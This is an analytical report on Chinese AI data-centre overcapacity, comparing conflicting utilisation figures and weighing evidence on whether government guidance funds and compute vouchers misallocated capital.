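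The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects that poorer inland cities may have to cut their compute vouchers if the vouchers bring no quick economic return. Jiangxi, an inland province, requires yearly performance evaluations of its vouchers under rules from its planning agency, 江西省发展改革委 (2026). The finance department is to use its own reviews when it adjusts the policy. The rules took effect in August 2026, so results may be some time away.

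## Idle data centres and the case that money was misallocated

Vouchers can help fill data centres only if they have idle capacity, and published figures on idle capacity differ widely. In early 2025, Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. In mid-2026, the industry ministry put the utilization rate of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%. Both figures could be accurate, because they cover different facilities at different times and probably measure different things.

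### What "idle" can mean

Overcapacity means data centres can supply more computing power than customers will rent at a price that covers the cost. Some spare capacity is normal because a new centre needs time to find customers and chips sometimes fail.

An official could truthfully call a data centre 60% used while a critic called it 90% idle, because there are several ways to measure use. A hypothetical centre has space for 100 racks, the cabinets that hold servers, and its operator has filled 60 of them with AI servers, so it is 60% full. The operator has rented out 50% of those servers, and the tenants run their chips half the time, so the installed chips are busy 25% of the time. A running chip does 40% of the calculations it could do in theory, so the centre delivers 10% of the theoretical computing power of its installed chips.

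The 10% figure is the most misleading of these, because no centre gets close to 100% on that measure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that 40 to 50% of theoretical speed is good for a cluster training a model, so a fully rented centre whose chips ran constantly would still look about half idle.

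Computing capacity can also be unsuited to customers' needs. Training a large general-purpose model takes about ten thousand advanced chips connected as one cluster. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained*, which draws on two Chinese magazine articles from November 2024, quotes Alibaba Cloud researcher An Lin on "fake" clusters of this size. Their owners have ten thousand chips, but the chips are spread over several data centres and cannot train one model together.

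### Where the 80% came from

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review published an article by Caiwei Chen about new Chinese data centres that stood empty. Chen took the 80% figure from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, and gave no method for it. The figure then spread through summaries such as AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Chen also spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company, who could describe empty buildings and struggling operators but could not measure a national rate.

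The wording is also loose. "Up to 80%" is an upper limit, and "unused" could mean unrented, switched off or never installed.

Still, the 80% figure is a plausible guess about the worst-filled new centres around the end of 2024. The Chinese magazine TMTPost, which ChinaTalk cites, estimated that AI data centres supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million of them. (A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.) About two-thirds of the capacity across all AI centres was therefore idle, and the newest centres were presumably emptier.

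The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported a utilization rate below 5% for privately held servers, citing a study by the State Information Centre, a government research body. That rate is for central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, so it has little to do with AI chips.

ChinaTalk's sources give several reasons for the idle capacity:

- **Too few customers.** Companies and local governments bought chips on the assumption that owning them would bring in money. Then many firms that had been training their own large models gave up, and demand for training fell.
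- **Poor operation.** Many buyers didn't know how to connect thousands of chips or keep them running reliably, so customers had little reason to rent from them.
- **Mismatched chips.** The business magazine Caijing described Chinese AI chips as usable but not yet good to use. It found the problem worst at centres run by local governments and state telecom operators, partly because they relied on such chips.

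Some industry insiders thought the waste from Chinese chips was worth it. They argued that foreign restrictions would probably tighten, so China needed to develop its own chips and software quickly, even if some early centres stood idle. This is a reasonable argument for some unprofitable centres, but it would justify almost any number of them unless someone checks that the chips are improving through use.

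Remoteness explains less of the idle capacity than it first appears to. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which have surplus wind and solar power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Models can be trained far from customers. CAICT puts the acceptable delay for a chatbot at about 50 milliseconds, and data can already travel between the main national hubs in about 20. Distance is a bigger problem for small centres outside the hubs that have poor connections and few local customers.

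### The official 71.4%

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Capacity in June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, so at least 64% of the 2026 total was less than a year old. According to the same article, the industry ministry's 71.4% figure was the "overall utilization rate of computing facilities nationwide".

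The idle shares of 80% and about 29% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the share fell. The older figure covers newly built capacity, whereas the ministry's covers all computing facilities, apparently including ordinary data centres that store company records and host websites. The two figures are also more than a year apart.

Xinhua doesn't explain how the ministry measured the 71.4% utilization rate. It is very unlikely to be a share of theoretical speed, because it would be far above what CAICT considers good. It may well be the share of racks in use. Sixth Tone reported that the NDRC wanted at least 60% of data centres online by the end of the year, but the 2024 plan behind that target referred to racks in use. If the ministry also counted racks, the share in use has risen from less than 60% in 2024. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't show how busy the chips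 are.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in use, computing industry | under 60% | 2024 |
| Card-hours used, AI data centres | about 33% | first half of 2024 |
| Activity of ordinary processors, privately held servers | under 5% | 2024 |
| New computing capacity unused | up to 80% | reported March 2025 |
| Computing facilities, measure not stated | 71.4% | June 2026 |

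Figures for single centres are also confusing. Xinhua reported utilization above 80% at a centre in Lichuan, a small mountain city in Hubei province. CAICT had earlier said that the same centre's "fill rate" (填充率) passed 80% within three months, which seems to describe capacity allocated to customers rather than chips in use. Lichuan is also a poor guide to other small cities, because CAICT chose it as a model case and the centre's 150 petaflops are less than 0.01% of the national total.

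A national average can hide very low utilisation at local centres. Suppose large, well-run centres have 90% of the country's capacity and use 78% of it. The other centres could be using 12% of theirs, and the national average would still be 71.4%.

The 10% share for weak centres in this example is plausible. Caijing counted at least 27.5 billion yuan of AI computing projects by local governments and state-owned companies from January to mid-October 2024. It expected Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to make more than 130 billion yuan of capital investments that year, and two state telecom operators planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing. The local projects make up about 11% of the combined total, although the local count is incomplete and the technology companies' figure includes other investments.

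There is some direct evidence that local centres lag behind. In November 2025, CAICT wrote that utilization varied widely and that centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms in particular needed to become more useful. CAICT has little reason to exaggerate these problems, since it is an institute under the ministry that promotes the centres.

CAICT also describes a platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, that pools 3,555 petaflops from 20 centres. It had served 17 companies and handled sales of about 24 million yuan. That is roughly 2,000 yuan for each A100 chip's worth of capacity, which seems very little, but the centres may also have rented capacity directly to customers.

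### What changed in demand

Around 2024, the main use of AI computing began to shift from training models to inference, which means running finished models for users. Baidu's daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, rose from 250 billion in May 2024 to 1 trillion in August. ByteDance reported a tenfold increase over the same period. Technical experts cited by ChinaTalk expected the surplus to last until about mid-2025, so the 80% claim appeared near the end of the period when they expected the most idle chips.

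Inference also gives small centres a better chance of finding customers. CAICT says a centre with a few hundred petaflops can run models or adapt smaller ones to a particular industry, though it is far too small to train a leading general-purpose model. A centre that looked useless in 2024 because it couldn't train such a model might have found customers by 2026. The ministry's average doesn't separate old centres from new ones, so it is unknown how many did.

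### Central warnings and curbs

In the strictest reported curb, which came before 2025, the NDRC stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, according to TMTPost. There were possible exceptions for centres that used Huawei chips and were in one of the eight hubs of the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme. This was a serious obstacle for cities outside the hubs that wanted their own centres.

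Official statements since then have been milder. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked a party conference whether every province really needed to develop industries such as AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A month later the vice-minister of industry, Xiong Jijun, promised to guide construction in an "orderly" way and steer local governments towards sensible sites, as Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) reported. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of the same month called for coordinating better nationally and matching supply more closely to demand. None of these statements limited what a province could build.

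The government has also tried to make better use of existing centres. Its action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets a goal of connecting most public computing power through common standards by 2028, so that a customer in one city can more easily rent idle chips in another. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could now monitor computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the ministry publishes the results by site, outsiders could see which centres are idle.

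Meanwhile, the ministry has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of total capacity by 2030, about 4.5 times the June 2026 level, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS in May 2026, and projects already running made up only 7.46% of its planned investment, according to Trivium China (2026). If capacity grew in proportion to investment, completing the planned projects would bring the region to about 3,700 EFLOPS, or 38% of the national target.

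Trivium asks whether expansion on this scale conflicts with the warnings against wasteful building. The two can be consistent if central officials mainly object to small, scattered centres with no customers. But a large centre in a hub can also be built too early, and a high national target makes it easy for local officials to justify building one.

### From idle chips to misallocated money

Capital is misallocated when it earns less, or achieves less, than it would elsewhere. Idle chips are evidence of misallocation but don't prove it. A centre that is half empty for a year and then full for four may still be a good investment, although AI chips lose value quickly. A full centre can be a bad investment if it attracts customers only by pricing below cost.

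Critics often treat waste as the natural result of how local governments compete. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, blames this competition for speculative overbuilding and fragmented infrastructure. Applied to guidance funds as well, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials gain from announcing funds and projects, whatever the results.
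2. Funds must invest a set amount locally.
3. Money therefore goes to weaker places and companies.
4. The money is therefore wasted.

There is good evidence that officials benefit from announcements and that many funds require local reinvestment. The argument depends more on whether weaker companies get the money and whether supporting them is wasteful. A company with little to show may be a bad investment or a good one that private investors have overlooked.

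### Evidence from 1,863 funds

The most detailed evidence comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which compared the investments of 1,863 government funds with those of private venture capital funds. Government funds sent 73% of their money through other funds, so the paper used shareholder records to trace it through up to four layers. This linked more than 90% of the money to companies that produce goods or services.

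The study's largest figure, US$912 billion, is the total capital of all the government funds by mid-2023, across all industries, not just AI. The funds had invested US$184 billion in 9,623 AI firms since 2000, or 23% of their total investment.

Even the smaller figure probably overstates the amount for AI. Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in China's company registration records for keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". They found about 1.4 million firms this way. A factory supplier that listed automation among its activities could be counted without having worked on AI.

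The study largely supports the claim that government money goes to weaker places and companies. Government funds were over-represented in poorer provinces, and private funds in richer ones, relative to each province's share of AI firms. By the time they received investment, firms with private backing had produced about three times as much software as those with government backing.

But the government-backed firms then increased their software production by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than firms with private backing. Beraja and colleagues think this conflicts with theories that stress corruption, biased officials or wasted resources.

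A firm that starts from a low base can grow by a higher percentage while adding fewer products. If a government-backed firm goes from 10 software products to 60 and a privately backed one goes from 30 to 150, the first grows by 500% and the second by 400%, but the first adds 50 products and the second adds 120. In the actual data, privately backed firms also produced more software in total.

Growth in software also doesn't show the return on the money. The study counts products, not sales or profits, and doesn't compare the extra software with what the government paid for it. Some firms might have grown just as fast without a government investor. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the investment.

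The case against investing locally is complicated by evidence that firms backed by a government fund from their own area later produced more software than firms backed by funds from elsewhere, even though the two groups had looked similar at the start. Local fund managers may know things about nearby companies that outsiders miss. A reinvestment requirement could still do harm, because a fund that has chosen five good local companies may then have to back five weaker ones to meet its quota.

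Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 received both government and private venture investment, and the government invested first in about 71% of these. The other 5,508 firms, or 57% of the total, had no recorded private venture investment.

Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought a stake directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was stronger for firms that had produced little software. This suggests that investors learned something from the government's choice, but it is less clear what they learned, because a government stake can indicate a promising product or simply good political connections. Beraja and colleagues think local favouritism is unlikely to be the main explanation, but they don't rule out corruption.

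The study can't settle whether money for data centres was misallocated, because its investment data end in 2023, before most of the idle capacity reported in 2024 and 2025 existed. It also measures software output, which is a poor way to judge a company that rents out chips.

### Guizhou's big-data fund

In Guizhou, a poor inland province, a large fund apparently made no investments. The government of Guiyang, the provincial capital, and a national insurance investment fund set up a big-data fund in 2016, when Chen Min'er led the province. They expected it to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Wei and colleagues write that the insurance fund contributed 20 to 30 billion yuan in the first two years, but such a wide range suggests that this was a planned amount, not an actual payment.

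After Chen moved to Chongqing in July 2017, attention shifted elsewhere. Wei and colleagues found no investments by the fund as of 2021, though their database may have missed some. A private equity executive told them that too few businesses in Guizhou needed big-data services, so the fund had few start-ups to back.

The case strongly supports the claim that officials gain from announcements. It is weaker evidence that local funds waste money on bad companies, since no company is known to have received money from this fund. If investors did pay billions into the fund, the loss was whatever that money could have earned elsewhere.

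The province's wider plan also did better than the fund. Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple stored data in Guizhou, partly because of its cheap electricity and mild climate. Xinhua still lists the province among the key locations for AI data centres. Wei and colleagues object that data storage adds little to the local economy. That is a fair criticism of Guizhou's development strategy, but the province may still be a sensible place for data centres.

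### What auditors have checked

We found no published national audit of AI or computing projects, but the National Audit Office has examined guidance funds in general. In 2016 it found that private capital made up only 15% of the money raised by 235 funds in 16 provinces. Private investors have a reason to reject bad projects because they risk their own money. If most of a fund's other investors are also state-owned, it can reach its target size without persuading many private investors that its projects are sound.

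Official evaluations were not designed to find misallocation either. Under criteria that the NDRC issued in 2018, financial performance made up none of a fund's score while it was investing and 20% at the exit stage. Policy goals, such as the amount of outside capital attracted, made up 50% of the score during investment and 40% at exit. A fund could therefore score well for years while investing in companies that would never repay it.

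Data centres should be easier to audit than start-ups because they earn rent from the beginning. Dezhou, a city in Shandong province, has required the contractor for a centre costing about 200 million yuan to run it for at least five years and meet a minimum annual revenue. An auditor could compare that revenue with the centre's costs long before a venture fund of the same age had final results.
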